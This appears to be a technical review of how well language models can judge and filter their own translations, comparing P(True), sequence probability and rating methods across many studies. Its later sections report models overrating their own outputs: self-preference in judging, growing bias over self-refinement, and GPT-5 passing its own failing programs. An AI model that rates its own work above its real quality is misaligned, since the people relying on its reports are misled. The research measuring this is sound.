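These differences greatly affect how many wrong answers a filter keeps. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a filter that keeps 90% of the right answers also keeps about 77% of the wrong ones when the AUROC is 0.65, about 65% when it is 0.74, and about a third when it is 0.89.

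*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports weaker results for questions about tables. P(True) had an AUROC of between 0.51 and 0.61 with three models. For Gemini it was 0.51, while the confidence Gemini stated in words reached 0.81, so P(True) evidently missed information that Gemini could provide.

### Which mistakes a second look can catch

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, had PaLM-2 models of five sizes analyse answers and then give a verdict. Larger models judged their own answers better on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, but models of every size did little better than guessing on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that wrong maths answers mostly come from slips in reasoning or calculation, which a second look can catch, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from false beliefs, which also mislead the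 model when it checks.

Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.74 from PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, so the failure isn't inevitable. Luo and colleagues made the task harder by selecting questions on which the models wavered and wrong answers that the models often gave. They also used the verdict alone, which doesn't distinguish a narrow "correct" from a confident one. Even without that selection, they found that verdicts were less accurate on questions where the model's answers varied more, which are the questions where a check is most needed.

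### Filtering before a vote

Luo and colleagues also used the verdicts as a filter. A model wrote 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and the most common answer won. If the leading answer was not far enough ahead of the runner-up, the model judged the solutions, and only those it judged correct counted in the vote.

| Model | One solution | Vote | Vote after filtering | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
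| ChatGPT | 76.3% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 3.03% |
| PaLM-2 | 80.7% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 16.09% |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 9.52% |

Most of the improvement came from voting. Filtering helped ChatGPT solve about 7 more of the test set's 1,319 problems, PaLM-2 about 18 more and GPT-4 about 5 more. The gains for ChatGPT and GPT-4 may be due to chance.

A vote can also make a weak filter look strong. Suppose 30 of the 64 solutions reach the right answer and the other 34 agree on a wrong one. A filter that passes 80% of the right solutions and 60% of the wrong ones leaves about 24 right and 20 wrong, so the right answer now wins the vote, but 46% of the solutions that passed are wrong. A translation filter usually has no vote after it, so every bad translation that passes ends up in the data.

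### Feedback tuning and reasoning training

Developers often train chat models on human ratings of their replies. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, probably because the training concentrates probability on the replies that get the highest rewards. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions.

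The same correction would divide every yes/no score by 2.5 and leave their order unchanged, so this kind of miscalibration does not harm a filter whose cut-off is chosen using labels. But Kadavath and colleagues did not try the correction on P(True), and they warned that more intensive training could distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature would not fix.

Models trained to reason before answering have given mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the stated confidence of reasoning models and chat models on the LifeEval test. The reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. The chat models' average confidence was 66.5% and their average score 52.8%, while the reasoning models' averages were within a point of each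 other. As questions got harder, overconfidence also rose much less in the reasoning models than in the chat models.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that, on questions from high-stakes fields that required long reasoning, the model's assessment of its own answer was the least calibrated method tested. A separate text model that read the whole chain of reasoning ranked the answers well, but the methods that ranked answers best were not the best calibrated. The two papers are compatible because this one compares self-assessment with other methods, while the earlier one compares reasoning models with chat models.

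Neither result shows how well a reasoning model orders its answers by P(True). Phalod tested one small example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the length-adjusted answer probability. Phalod read the probability of the next token, so the model could not reason before its verdict. It is worth checking how well a reasoning model orders answers before using it to judge them without reasoning first.

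The score at least seems fairly stable. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied conversations in which someone repeats a question, agrees with the model's answer or contradicts it. P(True) ranked the answers well at both turns and barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed. It changed mainly when someone contradicted the model with a different answer.

### Whether a model has special knowledge of its own errors

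If a model could detect its own errors better than another model could, that would be a strong reason to use the translator as its own judge. Kadavath and colleagues found slight evidence of this. They took two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text and trained each to predict whether it could answer a trivia question. On questions that only one model got right, that model's average estimate of its chance of success was 46% or 48%, depending on the model, and the other model's was 41%.

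*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that the strength of the judge mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B were trained to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, and tests without this training showed similar trends. A self-critique filter is convenient because it needs only one model, but these results give little reason to prefer it to a stronger judge.

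### Questions with several right answers

Most of these experiments use questions with one right answer, whereas a sentence has many faithful translations. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect of this difference with 539 matched pairs of questions. In each pair, one question has a single answer and the other accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

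Across five models, including GPT-4.1, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.58 on questions with a single right answer to 0.42 on questions with several. The PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26, the largest drop among 16 methods. Sequence probability does worse because several right answers split the probability between them. The drop in stated confidence is more worrying for a filter, because the model stated its confidence in a follow-up message about an answer it had already given.

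A model may have lower confidence in an answer because other good answers exist. The study did not test P(True), which may be more reliable when a question has several good answers. If it isn't, a translation filter will do worse than we would expect from results on single-answer questions.

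## Whether the score tracks good translations between languages

The benchmark that gave near-zero results on questions also provides the most direct test of a self-critique filter on translation. Vashurin and colleagues had the same two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B, translate French and German into English. They scored each translation with P(True) and with other methods, then measured how much average quality rose as they discarded the lowest-scoring translations.

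### French and German into English

The texts came from WMT, a yearly conference that evaluates translation systems. The researchers used up to 2,000 French items from its 2014 test set and 2,000 German ones from 2019, and gave the models no worked examples. They measured quality with COMET, a metric trained to predict human ratings. COMET needs a human reference translation, which a real filter would not have. The table shows the PRR for discarding up to half of the translations.

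| Method | Stable LM, French | Stable LM, German | Mistral, French | Mistral, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Sequence probability | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Sequence probability, adjusted for length | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Average token entropy | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| SAR (compares several sampled translations) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

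Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a low average means the model usually put most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

P(True) ordered the translations only slightly better than chance. It did a little better here than on questions with the same models, but sequence probability scored more than twice as high in every column and needs no second prompt. If a perfect ordering raised average quality by 4 points more than random discarding does, a PRR of 0.14 would correspond to a gain of about 0.6 points over random discarding, and a PRR of 0.34 to about 1.4.

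Sequence probability did surprisingly well, given the weak correlations with quality that Dinh and Niehues found. They used different models and a different measure, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but sequence probability can evidently still track quality despite the noise from competing good translations. The length-adjusted version still scored between 0.31 and 0.49, so sequence probability does not work mainly by giving lower scores to long translations, which may contain more errors.

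*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) repeats the test of sequence probability on the same two language pairs with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. Sequence probability had an average PRR of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36 when the models always chose the most probable next token. Combining it with a measure of agreement among sampled translations raised all three to about 0.5. When the researchers instead sampled several translations and kept the most probable one, sequence probability scored 0.25 to 0.38 and the length-adjusted version scored 0.56 to 0.69, so a builder who picks translations this way should adjust for length.

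### A different measure of quality

COMET reflects fluency as well as meaning. If two translations are both faithful but one is stilted, a judge of faithfulness should approve both, while COMET scores the smoother one higher. The test therefore penalises P(True) for failing to predict fluency, which a question about faithfulness does not cover.

Vashurin and colleagues also measured quality with AlignScore, a model that checks whether two texts agree in meaning. On this measure, sequence probability had a PRR of only 0.08 to 0.12, and P(True) had a PRR of 0.01 to 0.10. P(True) was marginally ahead for Stable LM on French, at 0.10 against 0.09. Much of the advantage of sequence probability may therefore come from predicting how natural a translation sounds. P(True) was still close to useless in three of the four AlignScore tests. Better prediction was possible, since one method that compares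 the meanings of several sampled translations had a PRR between 0.21 and 0.31.

### How far the result applies to other models

Both were small base models, and French, German and English are among the languages with the most training text. The benchmark also used the labels "True" and "False", which suit translation poorly, and based its score on "True" alone.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, give a reason to doubt that the models' small size is the main problem. They tested ten instruction-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including a version of Mistral 7B, on questions in six languages. Their score compares "True" with "False", just as the yes/no score compares "yes" with "no". The average AUROC was 0.82 on trivia questions, 0.80 on questions about particular cultures and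 0.69 on multiple-choice exam questions.

Models of this size can therefore often distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. With a current chat model, a well-built filter may do better than the translation results above suggest, although question-answering results can't show how much better. The probabilities were still badly calibrated, with average errors between 0.27 and 0.37.

### Asking how sure the model is of each word

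*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* tests a model's stated confidence instead of a yes/no score, but compares it with human judgements. At WMT in 2024, annotators marked the faulty parts of translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. The researchers asked two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, to assess their own translations from this set, using a new prompt that did not say who had written them.

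The researchers tried five ways of asking the model how certain it was of its translation. In one, the model listed the parts it was unsure of. In two others, it rated one word at a time, either with a number from 0 to 1 or with one of six phrases from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The last two used the same scales for single tokens, which are often only pieces of words. For the rating methods, the researchers chose a threshold on 100 sentences per language and tested it on another 534. The table shows F1 for finding the wrong tokens, averaged over the five languages.

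| Method | Aya23 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Phrase for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Phrase for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Every method beat random marking, but none performed well. An F1 of 0.17 could mean that 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong and the model marks 130, including only 15 of the wrong ones. Filtering is easier because it only requires detecting whether a translation contains an error, not locating it. Weak results on single words therefore don't rule out a useful score for whole sentences.

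Asking the model for its confidence and reading its internal probabilities worked about equally well, but the two scores were only weakly correlated, with a highest average rank correlation of 0.17 and some slightly negative correlations. The two methods seem to detect different signs of error, so combining them might find more errors than using either alone.

The models' stated ratings were also coarse. Both models used only multiples of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's ratings for words were multiples of 0.2. With at most eleven possible ratings, many words tie, and a threshold can only move in large steps. The probability a model assigns to "yes" does not have this problem.

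Llama 3 70B's ratings tended to underestimate how often tokens were correct. Chat models are often overconfident when answering questions, and the difference may be because nearly all the tokens in these translations were right. When rating whole words, both models also flagged punctuation too often and nouns too rarely, so it may be worth ignoring punctuation when using such ratings to find serious errors.

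### Prompted quality scores and a test on Pali

A filter can also use a rating of the whole translation. In 2023, Kocmi and Federmann introduced one such method, GEMBA, in which a language model rates a translation from 0 to 100. They found that prompted models could be strong judges of translation even without a human reference translation, and later that year they extended the method to mark individual errors.

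Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, used GEMBA to decide which translations a human expert should check first. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. From the resulting 46,479 translations, Metzger drew a sample of 3,000, chosen to include many risky ones.

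Metzger used three models regarded as stronger than the translators: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model rated every translation using only the source text, and Metzger averaged the ratings. The same models also labelled each translation as valid or as containing a minor or major error, with a human translation for reference. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the 3,000 translations by hand.

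A second panel, made up of the three translation models and Kimi K2.6, was closer in strength to the translators. No model rated its own work. The table shows how many of the major errors an expert would find by checking the worst-rated tenth or fifth of the sample.

| Judges | Source of the labels | Found in worst 10% | Found in worst 20% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Models | 81.6% | 94.7% | 0.970 |
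| Stronger models | Metzger | 47.3% | 73.6% | 0.924 |
| Similar models | Models | 61.4% | 79.2% | 0.885 |
| Similar models | Metzger | 36.3% | 56.0% | 0.789 |

The fall from 81.6% to 47.3% looks worse than it is. Of the 500 translations that Metzger labelled, 91 had major errors, so even a perfect ranking could put only 50 of those 91, or 55%, in the worst tenth. The ratings put 43 there, which is the 47.3%. In the larger sample of 3,000, the worst tenth held 300 translations, enough to include all 207 that had major errors.

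AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. It fell from 0.970 to 0.924 for the stronger judges. Two things may have contributed to the fall. The model labels probably make the ratings look more accurate than they are, because the same three models produced both. Metzger's sample was also harder, because it deliberately included translations on which the two panels disagreed and errors that the ratings had missed.

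The panel of similar models is the better guide to a self-critique filter, because the judge in such a filter is no stronger than the translator. The panel's AUROC against Metzger's labels was 0.79. If the ratings follow normal curves of equal width, a filter with that AUROC that keeps 90% of the translations without a major error would also keep about 56% of those with one. Under the same assumption, a filter using the stronger judges would keep about 23%. Even the panel of similar models had advantages that a self-critique filter lacks, because it averaged three opinions and avoided any tendency of a model to favour its own work.

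Averaging probably helped, since individual judges agreed only moderately. The rank correlations between pairs of judges were 0.57 to 0.73 among the stronger models and 0.44 to 0.60 among the similar ones. A single very low rating also often indicated a major error. In the larger sample, at least one of the stronger judges gave 60 or less to 4.5% of the translations, and the models labeled 80% of these as having major errors. This rule found only 53% of all major errors, so it suits a builder who cares more about avoiding wrongful rejections than about catching every bad translation.

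The models were stricter than Metzger when they assigned labels. They flagged 185 of the 190 translations in which Metzger found an error, but also 102 of the 310 that Metzger considered valid. They would probably flag a smaller share of valid translations on ordinary text, because the sample deliberately included disputed cases. Still, a filter that discards everything a strict judge flags could lose many defensible translations, especially of religious or philosophical texts that allow several readings.

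### Small errors in mostly good translations

A translation can be almost entirely right, unlike most answers to trivia questions. In the Pali sample, the stronger judges' average rating was 95 for valid translations, 87 for those with minor errors and 69 for those with major ones, so minor errors are much harder than major ones to separate from valid translations. People and models also disagree about what counts as a minor error. Of the 170 translations in Metzger's sample that the models labelled as having one, Metzger gave the same label to only 69. A yes/no prompt should state whether minor errors make a translation unfaithful, because otherwise the model will decide.

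Serious errors can also be very small. The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages, including the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as "sestry", which implies that the nurses are women. Little else in the sentence points to the error, so a judge that overlooks the clue in "men's" will miss it, just as the translators did.

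To deal with this, the benchmark attaches a specific rule to each example, such as a warning that "sestra" would be wrong here. Zouhar and colleagues argue that a model can apply such a rule even if it could not have translated the sentence correctly. Nobody can write a rule for every sentence in a large data set, but for texts about people, for instance, the filter could also have the model check whether the translation gives anyone a gender that conflicts with the source.

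The random baseline scores in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* imply that annotators marked about 1% of tokens as errors in Japanese and 8% to 11% in Russian. If a share p of the tokens is wrong and a program marks the same share at random, about a share p of the tokens it marks will be wrong, and it will find about a share p of the wrong ones. Precision and recall are then both about p, and so is F1.

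When errors are this rare, many rejections will be mistaken. Metzger estimates from the models' labels that 2.9% of all 46,479 translations have a major error and another 9.3% a minor one. Suppose a reviewer checked the worst-rated tenth of the collection and found 82% of the major errors, as in the sample of 3,000. Only 24% of the translations checked would have a major error, compared with 56% in the sample, where errors were more common. Checking that tenth would be an efficient use of an expert's time, but if a filter discarded it, about three-quarters of the translations lost would have no major error.

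The measure of quality also becomes unreliable when nearly all the translations are good. Zouhar and colleagues show four Czech translations of one passage from WMT in 2026, three by machines and one by a person. The human ratings, with the automatic metric's scores in brackets, were 70 (86.0), 90 (79.5), 90 (84.4) and 100 (83.2), so the translation that people rated lowest had the highest automatic score. A single passage can't show how good the metric is overall, and most of the marked errors were matters of taste. But if the differences between good translations are largely taste or noise, no score can predict them, which partly explains a low PRR. The average COMET score in the tests by Vashurin and colleagues was between 0.86 and 0.88, so their results may have the same problem.

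Sequence probability also tracked quality less well for longer outputs. Across all the tasks in that benchmark, its PRR under AlignScore fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those of more than 210. The short outputs were mostly answers and the long ones mostly translations, summaries and worked solutions, so the kind of task may explain part of the fall.

### High- and low-resource languages

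A lower F1 score in one language does not show that the model judges that language less well, because F1 depends on how common errors are. When Llama 3 70B rated each word with a phrase, its F1 was 0.23 in Russian and 0.10 in Japanese. Random marking scored 0.11 in Russian and 0.01 in Japanese, so the model's F1 was about twice the chance score in Russian and about ten times the chance score in Japanese.

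The score can depend on the language of the question as well as on the languages being judged. Yeom and colleagues kept each answer fixed and translated only the instruction that asked whether it was correct, leaving the labels "True" and "False" in English. On average, this changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 and the calibration error by at most 0.04. French instructions gave the best calibration, and Korean or Chinese ones the worst.

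Individual scores can change a lot even when the average changes little. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Changing the instruction language could therefore reverse the verdict on some translations, which is a good reason to use the same one throughout. Asking in two languages is also an easy way to find unstable verdicts among translations near the cut-off.

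On the trivia questions, P(True) ranked answers best when both the question and the answer were in English, and worst when neither was. A translation from Hindi into Japanese may likewise be harder to judge than one from Hindi into English, though the study did not test translations.

A separate judge can also be stricter in some languages than in others. Yeom and colleagues used another model to grade answers to the cultural questions, then compared its grades with those of human reviewers. The judge's acceptance rate matched the reviewers' in English and Korean, but was 11 percentage points lower in Chinese and 14 lower in Hindi. These figures are rough because there were only about 50 answers per language, but they show why a difference in pass rates between two languages may come from the judge instead of the translator.

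The Pali results are encouraging for languages with little training text. The stronger judges remained accurate on passages with rare words and few stock phrases, with an AUROC of 0.96 against the models' labels, compared with 0.98 on the most formulaic passages. A version of COMETKiwi, a model trained specifically to score translations without a reference, ranked the Pali translations almost at random. A capable general model may therefore be the better judge for a language that has no specialised scorer.

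But Pali may be easier than most low-resource languages, because English translations of these passages are freely available online and the judges may have seen them in training. The translations were also all into English, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that a judge's ability in the target language matters most. Grimbly's results on questions in African languages are another reason for caution.

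A weak judge can still be useful in such a language because there are more errors to remove. If 60% of the translations are faithful, a filter that passes 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones raises that share to 69%, but nearly a third of the translations it keeps are still wrong.

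## Why a model passes its own mistakes

When the same model translates and judges, the filter can miss an error for two reasons. Something the model has learned wrongly may affect both the translation and the verdict, or the model may favour text that resembles its own, whatever the quality.

The French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à Marie" means "He stood Marie up", but its literal translation is "He put down a rabbit to Marie". A model that hasn't learned the idiom might write "He gave Marie a rabbit". When the filter prompts the model to judge whether this is faithful, the model answers "yes" because the translation matches its own interpretation of the French. It would approve the same mistake in anyone's translation. Self-preference, by contrast, is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Such a model might approve a faulty translation of its own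 and reject an equally faulty one by another model.

### Shared misconceptions

Other errors are slips. A model that can translate the idiom correctly can still drop a number or skip a clause. It has a good chance of catching these slips when it checks its translation, as with the maths mistakes that Luo and colleagues studied.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 translations are bad. Half of these are slips, which the filter catches 90% of the time, and half are misconceptions, which it catches 10% of the time.

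| Errors remaining | Before filtering | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 82 |

The first pass removes 100 bad translations and leaves 100, of which 90 come from misconceptions. The second pass removes only 18 of the remaining 100. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the two passes are independent. If the second pass asks the same question as the first, it gets the same score and removes nothing.

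If the filter keeps all 800 faithful translations, the overall error rate falls from 20% to 11%. But the share of translations that are misconceptions stays at 10% (100 of 1,000 before filtering and 90 of 900 after).

A stricter cut-off doesn't help if misconceptions score as high as faithful translations. A score that ranks every faithful translation above every slip, but can't tell faithful translations from misconceptions, has an AUROC of 0.75 when slips and misconceptions are equally common (the average of 1 and 0.5). Correcting for answer bias doesn't help either, since a model that misreads the idiom will also answer no when asked whether the translation changes the meaning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this limit for checks that look for disagreement, which find no contradiction when an error is internally consistent.

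Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They did so more often when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were both more accurate. The overlap should be greatest when a model judges its own translations, because the translator and the judge are the same model.

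Different models may be less likely to share serious translation errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared four models' translations from Pali and found 150 passages with at least one major error. In 132 of them, only one model's translation had such an error. The study judged only translations that scored high on an automatic measure of drift, so it may have missed errors in the rest. Still, many misreadings seem to be specific to one model, and a different judge might catch them. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated mistakes even between two different kinds of judge.

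### Separating self-preference from real superiority

A model that prefers its own output may simply be right. If its translations are better than a rival's in 70% of comparisons and it chooses them 70% of the time, it has shown no bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract the verdicts of outside judges:

self-preference = share of comparisons in which the model prefers its own output − share in which outside judges prefer it

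On general instructions, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. The outside judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own answers relative to the outside judges, although the gap between Qwen and Llama alone would suggest self-preference.

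The base version of Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own German-to-English translations to those of Qwen2.5 7B more often than the outside judges did, by 2.5 percentage points. Such a small gap is hard to interpret because the outside judges' preferences can differ from people's by a similar amount. In a check on general instructions, the judges agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons, and overall they favored one model 3 percentage points more often than people did.

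Even after subtracting outside verdicts, poor judging can look like self-preference. Suppose outside judges prefer a weak model's answers only 5% of the time. If the weak model chooses at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and appears to have a self-preference of 45 points. Chen and colleagues measured 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version, and some of that difference may come from guessing.

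Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this. They take cases where the judge's own output is worse than a reference output, and record the probability that the judge prefers its own. Then they replace the judge's output with another model's output that also lost to that reference, and ask again. Only the excess counts as self-preference. Their results for German-to-English translation were:

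| Judge | Average probability of preferring its own worse translation | Excess over other models' worse translations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 3.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.3% | 8.1 points |

The excess was statistically significant for all three, but much smaller than a simpler test would have shown. Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The result was similar when the only replacements used were those that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This is close to an ideal test because it keeps the mistake the same and changes only the author.

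For translation, though, other models decided which outputs were worse, and two translations that both lose to a third can still differ in quality. The finding also offers little reassurance to someone building a filter, because a bad translation does the same damage whether the judge favoured it or missed what was wrong.

### Self-preference in yes-or-no verdicts

Those experiments had judges choose between two outputs, whereas a filter judges one at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closer to a filter. Their 12 judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a single output met a criterion that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. They then computed

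ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures, its ratio is 1.5. The ratio is 1 when the judge is equally lenient with its own failures and those of other models.

On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the ratios were below 1.2 and only two were clearly distinguishable from 1. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were 97% correct overall, so a judge can be very accurate and still be unreliable about its own failures.

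A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, while GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest. This grouping controls for difficulty that affects every judge, but not for misunderstandings specific to one model. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program, it would probably misunderstand it the same way when judging that program. The ratio of 20 may therefore be due more to such misunderstandings than to a bias towards its own text.

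The same ambiguity affects the most relevant study of translation. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test passages, translate them and grade all three models' translations. The study used these models because they had led the human evaluation at WMT in 2025, but it measured bias by comparing each model's ranking of itself with the other two models' rankings of it, not with human rankings.

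Averaged over translations from Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo into English, every model ranked itself first, though at most one can have been right. Part of the advantage arose because each model tended to translate passages it had written relatively well. But the bias remained when people had written the passages and the models only graded. Each model then ranked itself higher than the other two ranked it, by 0.30 ranks for Gemini, 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.30 for Claude. From English into Aymara and Bemba, the gap was only 0.11 for Gemini, and GPT-4.1 and Claude ranked themselves slightly lower than the other models ranked them.

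The researchers suggest that models recognise and favour their own patterns. Misreading the source could also explain the bias, because a model that misunderstands a Bemba sentence will judge its own mistranslation correct and another model's correct translation wrong. That would fit the weaker bias in translations from English, which all three models read well. It would also fit the tiny differences for Chinese to English, where Claude gave its own translations 5.63 out of 6 and the other two models' 5.58 and 5.54.

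*M-GATE* (2026) also found little self-preference when three models compared English sentences with versions translated into another language and back. Most of it came from Google's model, and it was negligible or not significant in the other two. The models compared only English with English, so they had less opportunity to repeat a misreading of the foreign text.

Telling the judge who wrote a text can itself create a bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models scored selections instead of written prose. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Hiding the author is not enough when the text has a recognisable style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested medical answers, concealing the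 models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A filter's prompt should still say "the translation" and never "your translation", because this precaution has no drawback.

A builder can test for both causes using unfaithful translations that people have labelled. If the filter passes its own translator's errors more often than other models' errors on the same sentences, the builder can have another model reword those translations without correcting them. A pass rate that stays high after rewording suggests a misconception, while a drop suggests a preference for the original wording. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by rewriting two models' answers in a single style. This cut the measured self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 points to 7.2, so style evidently explained some of the preference but not all of it.

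### Repeated self-refinement

In self-refinement, a model criticises its own translation, rewrites it and repeats the process. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, followed six models through ten rounds of this. The models translated 100 sentences into English from each of four languages: Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each translation started at 0, lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, and could fall no lower than −25. The researchers defined bias as

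bias = average of (model's score − true quality)

If a model scores a translation at −5 and the translation's true quality is −15, the bias is 10. The study mostly measured true quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference, converted to the same scale. All six models overrated their own translations and became more biased over the rounds. GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than the others.

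As a check, a graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before refinement and after the tenth round.

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. Since no score can exceed 0, a bias of 14.6 means that GPT-4's final translations should have scored −14.6 or lower on average, the equivalent of almost three major errors each.

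One source sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 wrote that four non-diabetic rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this translation −11. After two revisions, the translation still described four rats developing diabetes. The human rater again scored it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

The procedure itself explains some of the growth. It accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher, so the model's scores could only rise, even if they had been random. This definition of bias also combines leniency, misconceptions and self-preference, because it does not compare how the model scores its own work with how it scores others' work.

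Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating self-preference. A separate translation system translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrased the results. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but the models rated their own versions as improvements, and all three became more biased. Refinement also made the models' translations more fluent and easier to understand, and the models could have been partly rewarding those qualities.

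Feedback from InstructScore, a model that compared each translation with a human reference and reported the place, type and severity of each error, reduced the bias. Translations improved over five rounds, and GPT-4 eventually translated the diabetic mice example correctly. A filter for new texts can't use this feedback because it has no reference. Model size also helped, as the bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after the fifth round while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept rising.

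*MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder outcome in a system for translating Sanskrit verse. A judge from the same model family as the translators decided which drafts needed revision, and an unrelated judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Adding the revision step changed GPT-4o-mini's scores for only 51 of 999 verses, raising 24 and lowering 27.

The related judge also scored all 12 versions of the system higher than the outside judge did, by 1.9 to 6.8 points out of 100. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-preference, but the related judge may be more lenient in general. To tell the difference, both judges would also have to score translations by an unrelated model.

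### Choosing the best of many candidates

A builder may generate several translations of each sentence and keep the one with the highest score. This selects for good translations, but also for translations that the judge scores too highly. Suppose 5% of translations contain an error that always makes the judge give them the top score. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one contains such an error, and that a flawed translation is therefore kept, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 32 candidates, it is about 81%.

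Ordinary random errors in the score have a gentler effect. Let the score be true quality plus an independent error, with both following normal curves and having standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. If m is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal curve, then choosing the best of N candidates gives, on average,

rise in score = m × √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

rise in quality = m × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

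For 32 candidates, m is about 2.07. If σ_q and σ_e are both 1, the score rises by 2.9 and quality by 1.5. If σ_e rises to 3 and σ_q stays at 1, the score rises by 6.5 and quality by only 0.65. Selection still helps in this model, but the weaker the judge, the more the winning score overstates the improvement.

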